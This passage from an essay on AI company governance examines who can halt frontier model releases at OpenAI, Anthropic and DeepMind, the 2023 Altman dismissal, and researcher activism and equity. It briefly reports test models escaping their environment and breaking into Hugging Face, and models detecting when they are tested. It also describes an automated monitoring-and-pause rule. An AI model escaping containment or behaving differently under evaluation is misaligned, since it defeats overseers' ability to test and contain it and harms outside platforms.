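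But the shareholders' directors missed the fraud too, and they had similar reasons to welcome the sales. Companies without employee directors have also been accused of cheating on emissions tests. In 1998 Caterpillar, Cummins and several other makers of lorry engines settled US government claims that they had used software to do this. The Volkswagen case is therefore much stronger evidence that employee directors can fail to catch misconduct than that they cause it.

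The role in environmental protection that the Works Constitution Act gives works councils also did not cover exhaust from Volkswagen's cars on the road, because the Act defines that role in terms of the workplace's buildings, equipment and processes. The 1976 Act guaranteed that one of the ten employee directors came from the senior staff, but as far as anyone knows, this did not help either. The engineers who objected in 2006 had no right to put their case to the supervisory board, and the manager who overruled them had no duty to tell the board about their objections.

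## What formal authority do researchers at AI companies hold now?

Some AI researchers can stop a frontier model's release, but nearly all of them are company founders or outside board members. The researchers hired to build and test the models are in only a slightly better position than Volkswagen's engineers were in 2006. They can see some of the evidence and raise objections, but someone else decides whether to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about who makes that decision.

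### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for preventing severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The rules cover three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research itself. For a model within their scope, the decision goes like this:

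1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with any observations that should affect how the group reads them.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
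4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The researcher who suspects that her model can detect when it is being tested could say so in the first report. Under the framework, if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, staff should find a test that gets around the problem or cautiously estimate what the model can do. But she would get her six extra weeks only if the SAG and then the chief executive agreed.

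OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Management appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI already described the SAG as an advisory body in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. The group does not quite have a right to be consulted, because management may decide without it. OpenAI added that the group cannot "filibuster".

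The SAG does have the final say on some technical questions. It approves the scenarios of harm that the tests are meant to detect, and it decides in doubtful cases whether the framework applies to a model. This authority is close to the narrow grant of power that the economic models support, although the SAG's members are leaders whom management chose.

These rules still seem to be in force, even though they date from April 2025, before OpenAI changed its corporate structure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the April 2025 document for details of how the company decides on releases. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision, but two weeks later the company released GPT-6 Astra under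 the existing framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI can be penalised under California law if it breaks the newer document. That document gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a smaller role. OpenAI must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate".

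### Does the Safety and Security Committee approve every release?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether to release new models. Some press reports instead attribute that decision to the SSC. Sizov (2026), apparently relaying TechCrunch, reported in Ukrainian that the committee makes it for all new models.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial business. OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025 so that the state would not object to its restructuring, in which the commercial business became a public benefit corporation,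 a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose.

The memorandum also required the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI also has not explained which matters it counts as safety and security.

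The committee can therefore overrule the chief executive on a release, but no public document shows that every release needs its approval. In practice it seems to review many of them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice and had often caused delays by asking for more data before its final review.

This gives the SSC at least a hold, and possibly a consent right. The company's management cannot lift a halt, but the foundation's full board presumably could. Most of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board.

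Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback. That is encouraging, but it means the committee's power hasn't been tested against a chief executive who refuses to wait. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who can request a delay from people who can stop a system. It treats a power to stop as unproven until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. The SSC has come close to meeting that standard, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

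The committee's power has better legal protection than a company policy would have. The foundation must notify the attorney general before OpenAI makes any material change to that power, and disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco.

OpenAI also had to change what its directors may consider when the board or the SSC deals with safety and security. They may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. This is a large departure from the usual duty of loyalty. Under this rule, a competitor's launch date is a legitimate reason to hurry only if hurrying would serve the mission.

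The power to halt releases gives less control over models that are kept inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The SSC's remit includes safety practices during development, but the memorandum mentions the power to halt only for releases. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments.

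### From employees to outside experts

For a few months, senior researchers at OpenAI sat on the board's Safety and Security Committee. The board created it in May 2024 with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of alignment science, safety systems, preparedness and security. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board.

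In September 2024 the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman and the five employees left it, Kolter became chair, and the other seats went to three outside directors: a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. The committee gained the power to "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025), but OpenAI's own researchers no longer had seats on it.

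The change removed an obvious conflict of interest, since the chief executive had been helping to oversee his own decisions. It also removed the members who knew most about the models. Kolter partly makes up for that loss. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, so he can judge whether a test is sound, but he depends on OpenAI for the results.

The memorandum lets Kolter attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receive whatever that board receives about safety. He has no vote there because the chair of the SSC may sit only on the foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a related condition that gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

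Paul Christiano appears to be the second. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that he was joining its board and the SSC, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit in the same field and advised the US government body that tests frontier models. He kept the advisory post but will stay out of all the body's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI.

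Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment gives an alignment researcher a vote on a committee that can halt a release, which is more formal power than almost any researcher on OpenAI's staff has. But the memorandum gives that power to the committee as a whole, so he has to persuade other members to use it.

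Members also need time and help to use their power well. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described the committee's planned role as "pretty active". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and a prominent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

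A year later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The SSC's members work part-time. With a launch nine days away, they could easily end up approving whatever they are sent, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. But the company must give the foundation the staff and access it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

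OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council also has a role in safety. Korbak and colleagues addressed their open letter to it as well as to the SSC and the SAG, and described all three as having oversight responsibility for safety. There seems to be no public account of who sits on the council, who chooses its members or what it can do. It may influence the chief executive, but nobody can rely on its authority while the terms of that authority are secret.

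### Anthropic's founders, trustees and safety officer

Anthropic's founders, most of whom are researchers, have more formal power than the researchers at any other company described here. The company listed its shares in November 2026. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports, citing the company's prospectus, that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If they vote together, they can choose three of the seven directors.

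The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove the other four. It is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, including Christiano, who left in 2024 to work for the government. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

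The trust has no vote on a release. If the trustees thought that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could press the four directors they appoint to intervene, or replace them with others who would. Those directors could then outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. This gives the trust a great deal of power over who runs the company, but it works slowly. The vote would also go the other way if one trust-appointed director sided with the other three. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to bring release decisions to the board.

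Anthropic's safety policy gives a more direct role to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the version then in force. The officer's duties included approving relevant decisions to train or release models and making sure the policy had enough resources. The chief executive and the officer received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead.

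The officer's duty to approve releases may not amount to a consent right. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or to challenge the people who made them. If the officer had refused to approve a release and the chief executive had insisted on it, outsiders could not have known whose decision would stand. The post also depends on a policy that the board can change after consulting the trust, so a later version could strengthen or weaken the post.

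The officer has also been an insider. In October 2024 the job passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan. Both are co-founders, as is Dario Amodei, who was chief executive, and all three are researchers. They understood the models as well as anyone, and after years of working together they could disagree frankly. But a co-founder with a large shareholding is a strange choice to check another co-founder's decision to launch a model.

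### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted something like what Anthropic's founders have, but they had already sold their company to Google in 2014. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure. One idea was a form designed for nonprofits, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the report, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who runs DeepMind, told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

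Anthropic's founders could write unusual powers into their company because they controlled it from the start. DeepMind's founders had to ask Google to give up control after it had already bought the company, and Google declined, as Freeman and Lazear's model would predict. The founders have since gained real authority. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI research group into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of both, so he has great influence over what Google builds, even though Google can overrule or replace him.

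At DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. In a February 2025 version of its safety framework, DeepMind named both among the bodies that might review and approve its response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Under that version, DeepMind would make such a model generally available only after the "appropriate" governance body found the safety case adequate.

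That would be a consent right if outsiders could tell which body held it. Stelling and colleagues gave DeepMind 10% for oversight by a body outside the board, because its framework was unclear about whether the bodies it mentioned advise or oversee. The council members also work for Google, and a council could stop a release only as long as senior executives allowed it.

### What twelve companies put in writing

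Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. DeepMind had the third-lowest score, at 12%.

OpenAI and Anthropic scored well for almost opposite reasons:

| Feature of the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic |
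|---|---|---|
| Committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 10% |
| Executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% |
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% |

A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, so competitors already have most of what is missing. The gap between that score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but are still inventing some of the methods for analysing AI risk.

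The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They are also a poor guide to researchers' power. OpenAI scored 90% for the SAG, although management can ignore it. Cohere came last on governance with 7%, yet its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. On paper, that gives a researcher more say than anyone on the SAG has, although the chief executive can take it back.

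Few of the other frameworks give researchers binding authority. Nvidia described risk management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", but did not specify their roles. Microsoft put named senior executives in charge of risk, without requiring them to be researchers. Meta mentioned a leadership team that makes decisions about risk. xAI said only that it might survey employees about where AI was heading.

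### What ordinary researchers can do

A researcher with no leadership post has some right to information. At OpenAI, any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendations, though the company may hold back highly sensitive material. Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to sharing summaries of its evaluations with staff. Either rule would help the researcher in the example check whether her doubts had reached the decision-makers, but a summary might omit the detail that worried her.

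A researcher can also report a suspected breach of the safety rules. OpenAI has a procedure for raising concerns, and Anthropic's policy let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, or go to the board if the report was about the officer. But releasing a model based on a weak test may not break any rule. Anthropic also chose to seek staff comments before some decisions, but neither the comments nor the reporting procedures required anyone to delay a decision for her.

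The Preparedness Framework also does not protect the teams that produce the evidence. Management decides what resources they get. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is wrong, the framework would not have prevented such a decision.

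The strongest formal power that OpenAI is known to have given ordinary staff came out of the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June, employees had traced suspicious activity to one of the company's tests, but they advised that stopping the test "was not required". The break-in followed in July. In August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system with a different rule:

1. Automated monitors watch training and test runs in which capable models use tools.
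2. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm.
4. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is a hold, and it puts the burden of proof where NASA's engineers needed it, because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. A researcher who pauses an expensive training run is following instructions, so she is less exposed to blame than Thiokol's engineers were when they asked NASA to wait.

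The power is narrow, though. It covers training and internal use, and an alarm from the monitors has to trigger it, so a researcher's own judgement is not enough. If she noticed that a finished model seemed to know when it was being tested, and the monitors had flagged nothing, she would have to write to the SAG like anyone else. OpenAI has not said how long a pause lasts or who can end it.

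## How have AI researchers used the power they have?

In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever had far more formal power at OpenAI than any researcher on its staff has today. He was chief scientist and one of six directors on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. He voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within three days joined the campaign to bring Altman back. Since then, researchers at AI companies have relied mostly on informal influence, which they used a good deal in 2026.

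### What Sutskever knew and how he passed it on

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sat on the board alongside Sutskever. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had waited because removal was not feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures from the board eventually made it feasible.

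Sutskever told the three outside directors about his concerns, and they asked for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo that opened by alleging that Altman lied persistently, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to end them.

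Keeping the outside directors informed is a large part of an employee director's role. A chief executive controls much of what a board hears, and Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Sutskever worked with the executives every day and could tell the outside directors things they had little chance of finding out themselves. He also cast the deciding vote, since without his support the board would have split three to three.

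The memo was weak evidence, though. One section accused Altman of misleading Murati over a review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that assessed risky releases. This was the part of the memo closest to a researcher's expertise, but Sutskever said under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In 2023 he had thought he knew, because Murati had told him. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people whose experiences he described, and told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

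Murati later supported much of the account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. She also said he had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The directors could still have questioned more people before they acted. Sutskever's memo had suggested some names, but he did not know whether anyone followed them up.

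Sutskever also had a personal interest in the matter. In the memo, he complained that Altman had undermined him by telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. An outside director could have looked into this as one employee's grievance, but Sutskever was the complainant and the investigator as well as one of the directors judging it.

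### Why the vote failed

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. A committee of the next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors acted within their "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and did not expect to destabilise the company.

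WilmerHale also found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The 2023 episode is therefore a poor test of whether a researcher on a board would stop a dangerous release, although people often remember it as one. The former directors linked the dismissal more closely to oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner testified about a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". When OpenAI announced the results of the review, she and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight "should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

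The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but the trial did not settle who was right about Altman. The company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)).

The staff got the board's decision reversed within four days. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter, reprinted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, called for every director to resign, two new independent directors to take over, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise the signatories would go to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs.

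Sutskever signed it too. The same day, he announced that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). According to Calcalist, he later testified that he had feared "the company would be destroyed" if he did not change sides.

Altman returned as chief executive under an agreement reached on 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had suggested, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined from outside the company. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review. The new board included no researcher from the company's staff, and Sutskever left OpenAI that year.

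*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation for the failure. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from profit-seeking shareholders, who could neither elect its directors nor sue them. But they had also given shares in future profits to employees and to Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power. These "superstakeholders" wanted profits as much as any shareholder did, and they could also ruin the company by leaving. (Many employees were waiting to sell shares when the board acted.)

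A threat of mass resignation is usually hard to organise because the first person to resign may be the only one. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. By Monday evening, the directors stood to lose almost all their employees if they kept to their decision.

The 97% who signed the letter did not all do so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, but she backed Altman's return because she thought the company might fall apart. Signers who wanted to save OpenAI also strengthened the letter's threat, which was endangering the company.

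### What the episode says about employee directors

Sutskever's information and his vote are the best points in favour of having an employee on the board. But he was surprisingly bad at predicting how his colleagues would react to Altman's dismissal. He testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The law review chapter suggests that the board misjudged the staff because it was far removed from their daily work, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Sutskever worked there. Secrecy was also part of the reason, since he could not ask colleagues for their views beforehand without the risk that Altman would hear of it.

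An elected employee director would probably have understood the staff better, but she would have been much less likely to vote for the dismissal, since nearly all her voters turned out to oppose it. Elections might make a researcher on the board more representative of staff but less effective as a check on a popular chief executive.

Employee directors may also find it harder than outsiders to accept great harm to the company. During the crisis, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. He may well have been correct, as the staff would have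 continued their work at Microsoft. Still, a director who has spent eight years building a company is likely to need very strong reasons to let it fail.

Sutskever also had a large financial stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion in May 2026. He testified that, on the weekend after the vote, he had not worried about losing it, but nobody can verify that.

Colleagues' support also depends on the kind of decision. A six-week delay to one model does not force every employee to take a side, as dismissing a chief executive does. OpenAI's current safety committee has twice asked for delays without meeting resistance, according to its chair. A researcher with the power to hold a release might therefore keep the support of colleagues who would have signed the letter in 2023.

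### A petition from inside the industry

None of the researchers' campaigns of 2026 depended on a board seat. In the largest, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of late July, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to help slow the industry down (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (Euronews, 2026) connects the petition with the incident earlier that month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test.

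It makes sense that the signers went to a government and not to their own managers. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, and executives can always give that as a reason to carry on. Signing with people from rival companies was a way to answer that objection.

OpenAI then promised in August to revise its release rules. Brockman and five other technology executives later signed a safety agreement with President Trump, promising to accept independent audits and to stop AI systems from getting into places they should not. The agreement, reported in 鉅亨網's Chinese-language article *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, is voluntary, and neither promise commits the signers to slowing the industry. The petition may have helped bring about these changes, but the break-in had already given companies and officials a strong reason to act, and there is no good way to separate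 the two effects.

### Brockman's donations

The campaign at OpenAI over political donations had a narrower aim and a clearer result. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future. The group spends money on US elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, and has campaigned against some who want stricter regulation. Some OpenAI researchers criticised the donations publicly, and others argued about them in internal messages that Lovely obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026).

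Employees also made their own political donations. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' donations favored the side supported by Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called it "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Employees cause most distractions at work, so his explanation suggests that they had a large part in the decision. Public criticism had also been intense, and the midterm elections were about five weeks away, so the first $25 million had already been available for most of the campaign.

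Brockman may have since given the half of the pledge that he had told staff he would withhold. 鉅亨網 describes a $25 million gift from the Brockmans to the same group, though this could also be a late report of the first half. He had made no binding promise, so he was free to give the second half or withhold it.

Curi reports that OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company from resisting such laws to working with state legislators. If so, this probably matters more than the donation, because an audit law would bind OpenAI even if its staff stopped applying pressure. Their influence is also harder to verify, because the claim comes from the employees themselves.

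### The Pentagon dispute

At Anthropic, researchers seem to have influenced a negotiation with the US military. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

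Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal after the clash, but does not say what they asked for or who gave way. The company had set the limits itself, so researchers did not create the dispute and at most made it harder for executives to compromise. Whether that was good depends on one's view of the limits. The episode also shows how researchers' influence can reach into military policy, on which they have no special expertise.

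### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that received more than 115 million views. He wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He had worked there for four months, after a job at OpenAI, and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

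Curi describes this as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices, but Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would have to in future, because a company under pressure to race will start to "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that researchers deal with this every day.

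Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Anthropic is more open than most companies because its staff can say this in public.

Coxon issued a warning rather than a specific demand, so Anthropic had nothing to grant or refuse. The company is not known to have changed its rules afterward, and it went ahead with its stock market listing two months later. His warning reached a very large audience, and his resignation probably made it easier for colleagues to speak.

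But he could only do it once, and afterwards he could no longer see the models or argue in meetings. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which weakens the complaints of everyone who stays. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Campbell testified that when the company closed its long-term safety teams, about half her team left instead of taking other jobs there.

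### How executives and officials see it

Executives give researchers less credit for the changes of 2026 than researchers give themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. People close to the companies add that political opposition to AI has grown and that safety incidents have attracted more scrutiny. These pressures give companies a reason to shape regulation rather than fight it, if some is coming anyway.

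Both accounts can be true. A chief executive who already expects regulation gives up little by agreeing with the researchers, and agreeing makes them happier. A harder test would be a case where the researchers want the company to make a large sacrifice that nobody else is demanding. None of the four episodes was clearly such a case.

Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one moment and support it at another. One person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The critics are anonymous and may simply dislike the position OpenAI ended up taking, but they have identified a real problem with informal power. An official who makes a deal with a chief executive cannot know whether the company's scientists will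 accept it, or even which scientists matter. If the scientists had a formal right to be consulted, the company would at least have to hear them before it signed.

### Scarce talent and its limits

Researchers had influence in these episodes because few people can do their work. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employers also tolerate public criticism that would end careers elsewhere. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October suggested that this tolerance has limits.

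The more a researcher's departure would cost a company, the more she can influence its decisions by threatening to leave. In an invented example, delaying a model by six weeks would cost a company $300 million. A star researcher whose departure would cost $400 million could win the delay by threatening to leave, if the company believed her. A safety researcher whose departure would cost $5 million would need 59 colleagues like her to join her threat.

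A star researcher may know little about the tests that a safety researcher ran. The safety researcher may be much easier to replace, especially because her work delays products instead of improving them.

Researchers can also use their leverage against safety oversight. In 2023 employees used theirs to restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed partly for resisting its supervision. Researchers campaigned for more regulation in 2026, but they don't have to use their power that way. If the value of thousands of employees' shares depended on a launch and a safety committee delayed it, the employees might sign a similar letter demanding that it go ahead.

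### When models do the research

Much of this leverage depends on companies needing people to do AI research, and companies may soon need fewer of them. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to a securities filing that Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review its work.

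Writing code is only one part of research, so the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads matters more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised all of the work. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be a very fast change for six months.

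Automation could increase some researchers' leverage for a while. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so more work may stop when one of them leaves. But if a colleague can start directing the same models the next morning, the departure costs the company very little. In the example above, if the cost of losing a safety researcher fell from $5 million to $1 million, 300 of them would have to threaten to leave together.

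A staff letter like the one in 2023 would also carry less weight at a company whose models did most of the research. The 23 people who had not signed that letter by that Monday could not have run OpenAI without the others. With such models and enough computing power, a couple of dozen loyal employees might be able to continue, at least for a time. A chief executive could then ignore a walkout over safety, and a board could ignore a walkout in support of a chief executive it had dismissed, so the board's formal authority would count for more than it did in 2023. Researchers who expect to lose their informal power therefore have a reason to seek formal rights while companies still depend on their work.

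## What do AI researchers stand to gain or lose from the decisions they would oversee?

Formal rights would give researchers a say even if they were no longer scarce. But many of them would be voting on decisions that could change their own wealth by hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and could also affect their careers and friendships.

### Shares and share sales

The pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars go to a few stars. Curi reports that top researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, the timetables on which employees earn the right to keep their shares. Ordinary staff also have a lot at stake. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share in November 2026, its staff's options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion before tax and the cost of exercising the options, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*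 (2026). That is an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. About $85 billion of the total was in unvested stock units, which employees normally lose if they leave.

An individual employee's holdings can differ greatly from the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees hold more than $10 million each and 600 early ones hold more than $100 million.

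Most of these people can't sell their shares yet. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that current and former staff, and officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. The other locked-up shares can be sold in stages over the next year, many of them shortly after the company reports results. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring.

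OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its employees mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a chance to sell their shares. In November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. The employees who signed the letter demanding his return therefore had a financial reason to do so, though nobody can tell how much it influenced them.

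Later sales were much larger. OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a sale reported in August 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In the second sale, OpenAI itself bought the shares, at a valuation of $852 billion. The same article says that Anthropic's staff sold less in early 2026 than investors wanted to buy, possibly because some employees expected a better price after the listing.

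### What a delay could cost one researcher

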